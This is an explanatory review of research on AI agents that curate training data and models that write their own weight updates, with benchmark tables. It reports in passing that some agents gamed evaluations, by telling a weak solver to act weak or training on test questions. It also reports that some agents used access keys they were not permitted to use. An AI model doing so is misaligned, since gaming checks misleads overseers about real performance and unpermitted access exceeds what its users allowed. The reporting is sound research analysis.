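DataChef nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger general model, but a developer who knew which single dataset was best would have done better by using it. The paper's most striking result, 66.7% on AIME 2025, is in the last row, for which a human expert reviewed the eight highest-graded of 32 recipes and chose one. The randomly drawn recipe scored 30.0%, and the best single dataset scored 39.6%.

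Most of the improvement over the untrained model probably came from imitation. DataChef first learned from about 5,000 recipes written by the two larger open models. Reinforcement learning then raised its average grade by only 3.7 points out of 100. When Chen and colleagues replaced the quality grade with a fixed reward for any working program in an 8-billion-parameter version, the average grade fell by 0.5 points in familiar domains and 2.7 in new ones. They did not train students for these comparisons. Without the imitation phase, the model learned to write short programs that avoided the penalty for crashing but did little to improve the data.

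### Searching for a question of the right difficulty

DataChef's grader checks whether an example is correct and relevant, but not whether it is too easy for a particular student. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) has a weaker and a stronger model attempt each question before the question is accepted. An orchestrating agent directs a problem writer, the weak solver, the strong solver and a judge. In the main experiments, Kimi-K2.6 was the orchestrator, writer and judge. The weak solver was Qwen3.5-4B, which was also the student, and the strong solver was a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family.

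For computer science questions, the search works like this:

1. The writer reads a research paper and produces a question, some background, a reference answer and a rubric with weighted criteria.
2. A quality check rejects the question if, for example, the background gives away the answer.
3. The weak solver answers three times, and the judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against the rubric. If the average is low enough, the strong solver does the same.
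4. The agent accepts the question if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages below 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.20.
5. Otherwise, the agent tells the writer what went wrong, and the writer tries a question from a different angle.

All three conditions matter. Averages of 0.66 and 0.48 satisfy the first two, but the gap of 0.18 is too small.

Accepted questions took 6.59 rounds on average. In 80% of the failed rounds, the question was too easy for the weak solver. The writer usually began by asking for a broad summary of the paper, then moved on to specific steps of an algorithm or details of an experiment. With plain prompting, the weak and strong solvers scored almost the same (0.677 and 0.696), but on the accepted questions they scored 0.458 and 0.772.

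More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,800 accepted questions, of which 1,300 passed a final quality check. Kulikov and colleagues trained the student on these with GRPO and compared it with a student trained on 1,300 questions generated by plain prompting. Each test had 100 questions.

| Student's training | Easier test, from plain prompting | Harder test, from Autodata |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
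| 1,300 questions from plain prompting | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| 1,300 questions from Autodata | 0.774 | 0.632 |

Autodata's questions helped more, even on the test drawn from the other source. But the questions from plain prompting had to pass only the quality check, not the rule about the two solvers, so we can't tell whether the agent's feedback helped or strict selection was enough. Kulikov and colleagues could have tested this by generating many more questions with plain prompting and applying the same rule to them. The two datasets were also the same size, although Autodata used far more computation per question.

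### Legal questions that started too hard

On court opinions and other legal documents, plain prompting had the opposite problem, with the weak solver averaging only 0.159 against 0.717 for the strong one. Most of these questions would have passed the rule used for computer science, but the weak solver often scored zero on at least four of its five attempts, which gives GRPO little training signal.

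Kulikov and colleagues therefore dropped the fixed thresholds. A judge read the attempts, decided whether the question suited GRPO, and suggested changes if it did not. The weak solver's average rose to 0.283, and the typical spread of its scores on one question rose from 7.9 to 12.6 points out of 100. The gap between the solvers shrank, which would have counted as a worse result under the earlier rule. Students trained on 2,800 of these questions again did better than students trained on the same number of questions from plain prompting.

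The gains were much smaller in mathematics and physics, where the student could already solve about 77% of the questions generated by plain prompting before training. On an outside benchmark, training on Autodata's questions raised the student's score from 50.4% to 51.5%, compared with 51.1% for existing synthetic problems. On one set of validation problems, about half of the answers that changed from wrong to right did so because the student now finished within its token limit.

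### Does the judge favour its own questions?

Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and rubrics, supplied the training rewards and graded the tests. If its grading favors a certain style of answer, the student could learn that style and score higher without reasoning any better. Kulikov and colleagues checked for this in the legal experiment, where the test came from PRBench, a benchmark with rubrics by legal experts. They had GPT-5 regrade the same answers.

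| Model | Graded by Kimi-K2.6 | Graded by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.245 | 0.280 |
| Trained on questions from plain prompting | 0.343 | 0.377 |
| Trained on Autodata's questions | 0.393 | 0.441 |
| Strong solver, no further training | 0.358 | 0.404 |

Kimi graded more strictly than GPT-5, and Autodata's lead over plain prompting was smaller under Kimi (0.050) than under GPT-5 (0.064). Using Kimi as the judge therefore did not inflate the legal result, although regrading can't reveal a bias that both judges share, such as a bias toward longer answers. The larger gains in the computer science experiment are less certain, because Kimi was the only grader and also the source of the test questions and rubrics.

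### Improving the agent's instructions

Kulikov and colleagues also used an automatic search to improve the agent's instructions and surrounding code, without changing any model's weights. Kimi-K2.6 read records of failed questions, identified common faults and edited the instructions. The search kept only edits that raised the agent's success rate on a set of validation papers.

After 233 rounds of editing, the share of questions that separated the two solvers had risen from 62.1% to 79.6%. The rule for separation was looser here and allowed the weak solver to score up to 0.65. Some edits made the questions better, such as by requiring knowledge of the specific paper. Others fixed technical faults, such as rubric weights in a format that the software couldn't read. The gain was measured on the same validation papers used to choose which edits to keep, so part of it may not carry over to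 new papers. The paper's abstract describes this as an even larger performance gain than the basic method's, but no student trained on the improved agent's questions.

Some agents also cheated by telling the weak solver to act weak, which widens the gap without improving the question. Kulikov and colleagues restricted what the agents could change, but this only partly solved the problem. They acknowledge that Autodata judges examples one at a time and doesn't yet check the variety of the whole dataset. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates post-training tasks for an agent to practice on, so that developers can train the agent's weights on records of its work instead of only revising its instructions.

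### Writing one usable task

Autodata's agent had a fixed procedure to follow. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, tested what agents do with more freedom. The agent receives a computer task, such as reconciling a budget, and records of six attempts at it by a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It then has 45 minutes to write one new task, complete with a working environment and a program that checks the result. The score is a product,

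$$\text{score} = \text{gate} \times \text{difficulty} \times \text{quality}.$$

The gate is 0 if the task has a serious defect, such as a leaked answer or a plot copied from the original with new names, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality measures how many of the target model's characteristic decisions and mistakes the new task brings out, according to a list the agent never sees.

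| Agent | Tasks of suitable difficulty | Share of those without defects | Score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100.0% | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 14.6% | 100.0% | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.097 | $4.81 |

Getting the difficulty right was the main obstacle. Bad luck explains a little of this, since a task that the target model solves exactly half the time still falls outside the range one time in eight. But the agents also tended to test a draft once, make a large change and deliver the new version untested. Some added a catch to make the task harder, then explained it in the instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only agent writing tasks for itself, hit the right difficulty most often, but mainly by staying close to the original.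 Seven of its twelve tasks of suitable difficulty failed the gate.

With 180 minutes, Kimi K3's score rose to 0.541 at almost the same cost per usable task. It also ran at its highest reasoning setting, so the extra time may not explain the whole gain. The judge was Claude Opus 5, which is unrelated to the target model and to all five agents. This avoids family bias but doesn't measure how large it is. Luo and colleagues did not train a model on the tasks, and they note that nobody has tested whether training on tasks targeted in this way at a model's weaknesses would fix those weaknesses.

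### From the data to a trained student

In two other benchmarks, the agent also trains the model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to find data and train a small base model for a single test. In March 2026, the models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2% over seven tests, compared with 51.1% for the official post-trained versions and 18.1% for the base models with just a few examples in the prompt. Agents did beat the official versions on narrow goals. One trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's version, which has to be good at many other things, scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a ready-made official model, or generating data with access keys they had found and weren't permitted to use.

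These scores depend on an agent's programming and time management as well as its choices about data. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) isolated the data choices by fixing the training code and the student model, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model. The agents could change only the training examples and a few settings. The table shows the range across four agents.

| Benchmark | Student before training | Weakest agent | Strongest agent |
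|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |

The students improved in 20 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark and got worse in the other four. No agent was best on every benchmark. Meng and colleagues ran each combination once and chose the final student using the same tasks they used for its final score, so small differences mean little.

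In 14 of the 24 cases, the agent used feedback to improve on its first dataset. In the other ten, it never beat that dataset, which suggests that the agent is unreliable. Meng and colleagues stress that 18 of the 23 searches that continued past their best score ended below it, but this is weaker evidence because, by definition, no later score could be higher than the best.

In a separate trial, Kimi K2.6 prepared data to train a copy of itself, which had already gone through post-training. None of the trained copies matched the original model's 33% on SWE-bench Pro. The first one that Meng and colleagues could test scored 8%, because the agent's conversion program had dropped the results of tool calls from the examples. The best scored 22% after training for a single step on one tiny example. That little training barely changes a model, so some of the 11-point gap probably came from chance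 or from differences in how the two models ran.

### Giving the agent a menu

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* that agents do better with more structure. Their agent first compiles a menu of data sources, ways to generate more data, mixtures and training settings. A language model proposes several combinations from the menu, and Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials, picks the most promising one. The system then trains a student with that combination, measures its scores and adds them to the record of trials. The search uses a grounded reward, but the agent's weights stay fixed.

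In one search for ways to raise a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on a programming test, training on an existing dataset brought the score to 52.4%. Adding rewritten problems raised it to 55.5%, and adding corrections of the student's own mistakes on separate problems raised it to 62.2%. Reinforcement learning and better settings raised it to 64.6%.

The main comparison gave each method 20 hours on one GPU to train a student for six tests at once. AutoTrainess, one of the competing methods, guides the agent through a fixed workflow but has no menu.

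| Student | Agent's model | Free agent | AutoTrainess | Menu | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.1 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5.4 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 41.1 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8 | 38.4 | 53.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 | 17.6 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 69.5 |

The menu's lead ranges from almost nothing to 25.7 points. About 60% of the 25.7-point lead comes from the function-calling test, where both competing students scored zero and the menu's student scored 93%, so much of the benefit comes from avoiding complete failures. Switching the agent's model changed the average score by 5.3 points with the menu, 14.9 with AutoTrainess and 25.6 with a free agent. The search picked its recipes using half the questions in most of the tests, so all the menu's scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on new questions.

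Removing the menu and its ready-made workflow lowered the average from 45.3 to 34.5 for the smaller student and from 53.8 to 40.3 for the larger. Replacing the language model's proposals with random combinations from the menu lowered the averages only to 44.0 and 50.2. The agent's judgement seems to matter more in compiling good options than in choosing among them.

Free agents also tend to stick with their first strategy and to change the data and the training settings at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped. *TrainExplorer* (2026) addresses both habits with an agent that draws strategies from a library of more than 300 papers and changes one component per trial. This raised the average PostTrainBench score with GLM-5.2 from 31.7% to 39.0%. Without such a system, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.2%, well above the best result in March but far below the official versions' 51.1%.

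## How does a model learn to write its own updates?

Kimi K2.6 prepared training data for a copy of itself, but it wasn't trained to prepare better data the next time. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that adds this training. A model reads new material and writes a self-edit, which is the data for its own update. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit and takes a test. The model is then trained to write more self-edits like the ones that improved the copy's test results.

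### One round of SEAL

Zweiger and colleagues, at MIT, first used SEAL to store facts in a model's weights. They took passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia extracts with questions about them. A model normally has the passage in front of it when it answers. Here it had to answer without the passage, so it could rely only on what its weights contained. The model was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and one round worked as follows:

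1. The model reads a passage and lists implications that follow from it directly or indirectly. It writes five such lists for each of 50 passages, and each list is one self-edit.
2. A fresh copy of the model trains on a self-edit with LoRA, treating each line as a separate document.
3. The copy answers the questions about the passage, usually about five, without seeing it. GPT-4.1 compares the answers with the reference answers.
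4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 with three random seeds and averages the results.
5. For each passage, the algorithm keeps the self-edit with the highest average. The original model then trains to write these 50 winners when it sees the corresponding passages.

The model might restate the entry on Lake Baikal as "No lake is deeper than Lake Baikal" and "Lake Baikal is usually frozen in March". Such restatements can help because a question may start from a different part of a fact than the passage does. Training on a sentence that begins with "Lake Baikal" makes that sentence more probable, but it doesn't reliably teach the model to answer "Which lake is the deepest?"

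The algorithm uses the copies only to produce scores, then discards them. The original model keeps its improved ability to write self-edits, which it gains by imitating only 100 winning self-edits over two rounds.

### Why old rewards go stale

Unlike the correctness of an answer to a sum, the value of a self-edit depends on the model that trains on it. A list that taught last week's model three new facts may teach today's model only one, or today's model may learn less easily from its wording. Rewards measured with earlier weights can therefore be wrong for the current model. In reinforcement learning terms, the state includes the model's weights as well as the passage, although the model can read only the passage. To keep the rewards current, Zweiger and colleagues collect new self-edits in every round and score them with copies of the current model.

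The changing weights also complicate the gradient. A small change in the weights alters which self-edits the model writes and also how much each one would help. Zweiger and colleagues ignore the second effect and treat each reward as a constant. If $e_{ij}$ is the $j$th self-edit for passage $C_i$ and $r_{ij}$ is its reward, the direction of improvement is then approximately the average

$$\operatorname*{avg}_{i,j}\big[\,r_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e_{ij} \mid C_i)\,\big].$$

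If every reward is either 1 or 0, the failures add nothing to this average, which leaves the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the successes. Zweiger and colleagues adopted this method, called ReST-EM, after they tried GRPO and PPO and found the training unstable.

The paper doesn't explain the instability, but noise may have contributed. With five questions per passage, one more correct answer raises a copy's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and GRPO can amplify such chance differences. Filtered imitation also rewards self-edits that scored well by luck, but it never pushes the model away from those that scored badly. However, a model that imitates only high-scoring self-edits may soon write the same kind every time.

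### Results on SQuAD

Zweiger and colleagues tested the trained model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one test, a separate copy of the model learned each passage. In the other, a single copy learned all 200 at once, from five self-edits per passage.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
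| Passage and untrained self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. After SEAL's training, the model's self-edits scored 7.3 points higher than the untrained model's in the first test and 2.8 points higher in the second, although the training rewards had come only from single passages. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 in the first test was about seven questions.

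The second comparison with GPT-4.1 is uncertain because the results changed in a later version of the paper. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a short web summary, lists 58.2% for SEAL with 200 passages and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data, which puts GPT-4.1's data ahead instead of SEAL's.

The wording of the instruction also had a large effect. Zweiger and colleagues repeated the single-passage test with four other prompts:

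| Instruction to the model | Untrained | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

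Asking the untrained model for a long list, or for several rewrites, worked better than two rounds of training with the original prompt. It also worked better than using implications written by GPT-4.1, so the headline comparison is weak evidence of which model writes better. SEAL probably learned, in part, to write more, since the self-edits became longer and more detailed with training in the example that Zweiger and colleagues print. Training still helped with every prompt. Two rounds added 2.5 points for the long list and between 6 and 11 points for the others.

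A developer can also generate more text. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, report that SEAL's setup reaches 58.2% with five samples per passage and 70.74% with 27. Their own method uses seven fixed prompts and no reinforcement learning. The prompts ask a model, for example, to explain key concepts, or to write a case study or a discussion between two readers. The team generated up to 3,200 samples per passage, or about 120 million tokens for the 200 passages.

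With equal amounts of training text, the fixed prompts matched or beat SEAL at large scale. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning can make a small amount of text more useful, but the trained model's samples resemble one another, so each further sample adds less. SEAL's advantage is therefore clearest when the model can write only a few samples per passage, but training it to write them takes far more computation than writing a few more samples.

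### Choosing settings for puzzles

In SEAL's second task, the model configured its own training for puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, instead of writing text to learn from. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Earlier work had shown that a model does better if it first trains briefly on the example pairs and on altered versions of them, such as rotated or mirrored grids.

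Each self-edit here specified which of four groups of alterations to use, whether to compute the loss on all tokens or only on the output, and the learning rate and number of epochs. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct wrote 15 self-edits for each training puzzle and was then trained to imitate those that led to a correct solution. This took one outer round of two to three hours.

On new puzzles, 72.5% of the trained model's self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before training. Without any update, the model solved none of the puzzles. The sample was tiny, with 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles. The model wrote five self-edits for each test puzzle, so the improvement was from 8 successes in 40 to 29 in 40.

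Zweiger and colleagues had also chosen only puzzles that this small model could solve with good settings. One human-designed configuration solved all eight test puzzles, so a model could do well by learning to output one good configuration every time. The result shows that SEAL can find workable settings, but not that it can adapt them to each puzzle.

### The cost of a reward

Computing each reward on SQuAD requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round needs 750 such runs (50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three seeds per self-edit) and takes about six hours on two H100 GPUs. These figures are for a 7-billion-parameter model and passages of about a paragraph.

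SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it trains on, so it can't learn from unlabelled text. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. They did not test this, and a model that writes both its training data and its test questions could earn high rewards by asking easy questions.

In an interview for VentureBeat's *Self improving language models are becoming reality with MITs updated SEAL*, SEAL co-author Jyothish Pari said that larger models wrote better self-edits in the team's experiments. He also said that updating weights while a model is in use would require new infrastructure, and that the team had not tested whether the skill of writing self-edits transfers to entirely new domains or model architectures.

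### Letting the model invent the template

People wrote all of SEAL's prompts, and the choice of prompt changed results by more than 12 points in some comparisons. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could find a better prompt. They used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, because earlier Qwen models often failed to write usable instructions.

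In each round, the model wrote five templates before seeing any passage. Each template contained an instruction for turning a passage into training data, together with settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. The model then applied each template to 50 passages, three times each, which gave 750 self-edits. Copies of the model trained on these self-edits and then answered questions. The model learned to imitate the two best templates for each passage and the best data written with them.

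One version had no memory of earlier rounds beyond the model's weights. The other kept an archive and showed the model the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores. This version started with four templates based on SEAL's results. Cheong and colleagues also ran SEAL's procedure with two of its original prompts. The table shows accuracy on 200 passages that the model had not trained on.

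| Rounds of training | "Implications" prompt | "Rewrite" prompt | Own templates, no archive | Own templates, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The model's own templates reached 45.1% at best, compared with 50.3% for the "rewrite" prompt before any training. Without the archive, they did about as well as the weaker of the two human prompts. Many of them were instructions to write metaphors (such as comparing a concept to a gear in a machine), conditional statements and paradoxes, while SQuAD's questions are about specific facts from the passage.

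The very low result of 4.4% came from one template that set a learning rate high enough to damage the model. In each test round, the model wrote one template and used it for all 200 passages. Some of the variation between rounds may therefore come from which template the model happened to write, and the published margins of about three points don't account for this.

The templates soon became uniform. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the instructions in a round rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. Filtered imitation explains much of this, because if one template is slightly better than the rest on most passages, it supplies most of the examples that the model imitates, and the next round contains more templates like it.

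The archive made the problem worse because it hardly changed. No new template displaced the two that scored best at the start, so the model kept seeing the same two examples of success. It ended up combining them into an instruction to paraphrase the passage in several formats and then list implications. The competition was also somewhat unfair, because the two leading templates had scores from SEAL's own experiments, which used a different model and trained it on the passage as well as the self-edit. Cheong and colleagues left the passage out of training so that only the model's own text could produce a gain.

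Training with the "rewrite" prompt lowered accuracy by almost ten points over four rounds, whereas in SEAL's experiments it raised accuracy by six points over two. Cheong and colleagues suspect that longer rewrites contain more small errors, so filtered imitation favours shorter, safer ones, which gradually leave out more facts. The rewrites did get shorter, but the setup also differed from SEAL's in its model, grader, number of winners and missing passage, and no experiment tested these causes separately. The decline does show that SEAL's gains depend on details of the training and don't automatically carry over to another model.

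### A temporary update for each problem

A model can also write a self-edit for a single problem, train on it, solve the problem and then discard the update. Kaya and Rui (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to do this for mathematics in *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis*. Their method, MASS, rewards each example in a self-edit separately, while SEAL gives one reward to the whole self-edit.

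During training, the model reads a problem and writes 12 related practice problems with solutions. A second, smaller network, the scorer, gives each example a weight $s_i$ between 0 and 1. A temporary LoRA update then takes two steps that lower the weighted loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{12} s_i\, L(\theta; p_i, a_i),$$

where $p_i$ is a practice problem and $a_i$ its solution. The updated model $\theta'$ attempts the original problem, and the algorithm computes how its loss there depends on each weight. The reward for an example is

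$$r_i = -\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}(\theta')}{\partial s_i},$$

a metagradient that is positive if giving the example more weight would have helped. The scorer learns from the same derivatives, and the model learns to write better examples through an update like GRPO's. SEAL trains 15 copies to obtain rewards for five self-edits, whereas MASS gets 12 rewards from one differentiated update.

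Kaya and Rui trained MASS on 1,000 problems for about 100 steps. For each test problem, the model wrote six practice examples, trained on them with equal weight given to each, and then answered. It no longer needed the scorer. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 43.6% |
| Brief training on real problems from MATH | 41.2% |
| Brief training on the untrained model's own examples | 46.6% |
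| Ordinary GRPO training to solve problems | 49.1% |
| MASS, with reference solutions during training | 54.1% |
| MASS, with only a check of the final answer during training | 59.0% |

The gain of 15.4 points is large, and the untrained model's examples account for only three of them. But MASS also trains the model directly to solve the 1,000 problems, to maintain its problem-solving ability. Kaya and Rui don't report how well the trained model does without the temporary update, so some of the gain may come from this direct training rather than from the practice examples. The result for ordinary GRPO training suggests that it could account for several points.

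MASS did better without the reference solutions. Without them, the updated model attempted each training problem six times, and the solutions that passed the check became the targets. A model may learn more easily from its own correct solutions than from those in a textbook, but the improvement could also come from differences in how the two versions trained the model to solve problems.

Because each update is temporary, errors can't build up from one problem to the next. But the model retains nothing it has just practised, and it has to write examples and train again for every new problem. Kaya and Rui give no running times. Separate weights for every question would seriously complicate a service that answers many users at once.

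### Forgetting after a series of updates

If a model keeps its updates, each new one can damage what earlier ones stored. Zweiger and colleagues tested this by applying SEAL's self-edits for eight passages in succession. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. SEAL's reward covers only the current passage, so training does not discourage the model from overwriting what it learned from previous ones.

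One response is to check each update before accepting it. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, added such a gate to SEAL's code. After each self-edit, the gate measures how much the model has forgotten about earlier passages. If the loss $f$ exceeds a limit $\epsilon$, the algorithm shrinks the update $\Delta$ and looks for the largest factor $\alpha$ that satisfies

$$f(\alpha \Delta) \leq \epsilon.$$

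The gate rejects the update if even the smallest permitted factor fails. Hoy and Celik tried three measures of forgetting: the drop in accuracy on earlier questions, the loss of confidence in the model's answers, and the divergence of its predictions from those before the update. The gate based on accuracy gave the largest overall improvement over sequences of eight self-edits with Qwen2.5-7B. The other two gates allowed similar drift in the model's predictions but led to lower accuracy, so limiting drift is an imperfect substitute for testing accuracy on earlier questions.

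Their main results compare the gates with one another but not with ungated updates, and they show the better of two evaluations for each gate. The results are therefore more useful for choosing a gate than for estimating how much forgetting a gate prevents. Every check also adds computation, and the number of earlier questions grows with every accepted update.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, made forgetting part of the reward. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, doesn't write the training text. It reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers, and a LoRA update then changes only those layers. A frozen model trained with SEAL supplies the implications. For an update at passage $t$, the reward is

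$$r = \operatorname{Acc}_t - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\big(b_s - \operatorname{Acc}_s\big),$$

where $\operatorname{Acc}_s$ is the updated model's accuracy on the questions for passage $s$, and $b_s$ is its accuracy just after it first learned that passage. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that an update reaches 60% on the third passage but lowers accuracy on the first two by 10 and 30 points. The average loss is 20 points, so the reward is 0.4. An update that reaches only 50% but causes no forgetting earns 0.5.

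During training, the model proposes ten lists of layers for each passage, and the algorithm tests all ten and keeps the best update. The updated model then chooses the layers for the next passage. After 50 passages, the algorithm goes back to the weights from the start of the round and trains them to prefer the lists that earned higher rewards. The aim is a starting model that still chooses well after its own updates have changed it. Filtered imitation failed here too, because the model soon repeated a few lists. Wang and colleagues instead used a method that learns from pairs of better and worse choices.

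They then gave the trained model 100 new passages in sequence. The first column below shows average accuracy on each passage just after the model learned it, and the second shows accuracy on earlier passages after it learned the last one.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.17% | 28.17% |
| SEAL's procedure, one passage after another | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| Always update the last ten layers | 28.78% | 20.10% |
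| Learned choice, no penalty for forgetting | 34.30% | 14.64% |
| Learned choice, with penalty | 35.40% | 20.46% |

SEAL's procedure collapses much further here than in the test with eight passages. Forgetting newly learned facts can't fully explain this, because the model could answer 28% of the questions before any updates. The updates also damaged its general ability to answer questions.

The penalty for forgetting clearly helped, but even the best method ended with a lower score on earlier passages than the model had at the start. Someone who wanted answers about all 100 passages would have done better by not updating the weights at all. Always updating the last ten layers preserved almost as much as a learned choice of what to update. Learning that choice mainly helped the model absorb each new passage.

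Wang and colleagues also tested a reward that doesn't require questions. It measures how much more probable an update makes the current text, and subtracts a penalty if earlier texts become less probable. The model learned long documents in segments of 2,048 tokens and then answered a question without seeing the document. On documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, it scored 37.0%, compared with 23.0% when it updated on every segment without choosing which layers to change. The original model scored 35.5% when given the whole document to read, and training on the whole document at once produced 41.5%. The test had only 20 documents of this length, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

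None of this reduces the computation needed to calculate the rewards. For the fiftieth passage in a training round, the algorithm has to test each of ten updated models on the questions for 49 earlier passages. It also has to process the passages in order, because each update changes the model that chooses the next update, which limits how much work can run in parallel. After training, the model makes only one choice and one update per passage.

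There may also be a limit to how much a model can store this way. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes four successive updates, each with 500 generated facts, that wrote to the same restricted part of a model. After the fourth update, the model's recall of the first set had fallen to 31% of its original level. Each update used a constant fraction of the remaining capacity, and at the measured rate twelve updates would use 90% of the total. The four sets had the same format and vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the subject changes.

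*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) goes further than SEAL by dropping the training data altogether. The model compares its internal activity on right and wrong answers and writes a short program that changes its weights directly. If the edited model solves more held-out problems, the algorithm keeps the change, and the edited model writes the next program. This avoids fine-tuning for each edit, but it leaves no training text for a person to read, only the program that changes the weights.

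## Is a separate curator better than a model that updates itself?

A model that updates itself, as in SEAL, needs no second model. The text it writes may also suit it as training data, because it already assigns the wording high probability. A reward that comes from training a copy of the model reflects what that particular model can learn.

A separate curator can specialize. SOAR's curator learned to write good practice problems without getting better at solving the hard ones. Teaching and solving therefore seem to be partly different skills, and training the same weights for both may limit how well the model learns each. A separate curator can also serve many students while its weights stay fixed, but it may go out of date as those students improve.

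A separate curator can be a different model or a second set of trained weights on the same base model. The most direct comparisons use a second set of weights.

### Two adapters on one frozen model

*RoDeL*, from November 2026, gives the curator and the student separate LoRA adapters on a frozen Qwen3.5-4B. The aim is to store a document in a model's weights and answer questions about it later without the document. With the entry on Lake Baikal, this would work as follows:

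1. A second model, Qwen3-4B, reads the entry and writes questions such as "How deep is Lake Baikal?"
2. The curator reads the entry and answers each question, with its reasoning.
3. A third, smaller adapter trains on these answers without the entry. It becomes the memory of that document.
4. The student, which has the memory and its own adapter but not the entry, answers a new question, such as when ice covers the world's deepest lake.

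The student's adapter therefore learns a general skill, which is to read facts out of a memory, while the facts themselves are in the memory adapter. Its reward $r$ is the overlap in words between its answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, or −2 if it reaches the limit of 1,024 tokens without an answer. The curator writes four sets of answers for each document, and each set trains its own memory. Set $i$ earns

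$$R_i = r_i - 2b_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the student's reward with that memory and $b_i$ is the share of the curator's own answers that were unfinished or empty. If the student scores 0.8 and a tenth of the curator's answers ran too long, the set earns 0.6. GRPO then compares the four sets.

The researchers tried two training schedules. In the sequential one, the student trains for one pass over the documents with the curator frozen, and then the curator trains for one pass with the student frozen. Three rounds of this make six passes. The simultaneous schedule has three passes, but each batch updates both adapters and uses the same four memories for both rewards. The student gives 16 answers to each question per pass, four from each memory, compared with four in the sequential schedule. The two schedules took almost the same time, 35.8 and 37.2 hours on eight GPUs.

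### Leads over SEAL and PaST

The training set had only 270 documents, each with one question whose answer was known. They came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages. The in-domain tests used new questions from these two collections, while the out-of-domain tests used eight other collections, with documents ranging from single paragraphs to film scripts and long conversations.

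The researchers rebuilt two earlier methods with the same model and documents. The SEAL-style baseline has one adapter that both writes and answers. The other follows PaST (Tang, Wang and Zhang, *Knowledge is Not Enough*, 2026), which trains only the student's ability to use what it has stored. The table shows each method's word overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100, at its best point in training.

| Method | In domain | Out of domain |
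|---|---|---|
| Neither role trained | 23.4 | 30.1 |
| SEAL-style, one shared adapter | 33.2 | 44.3 |
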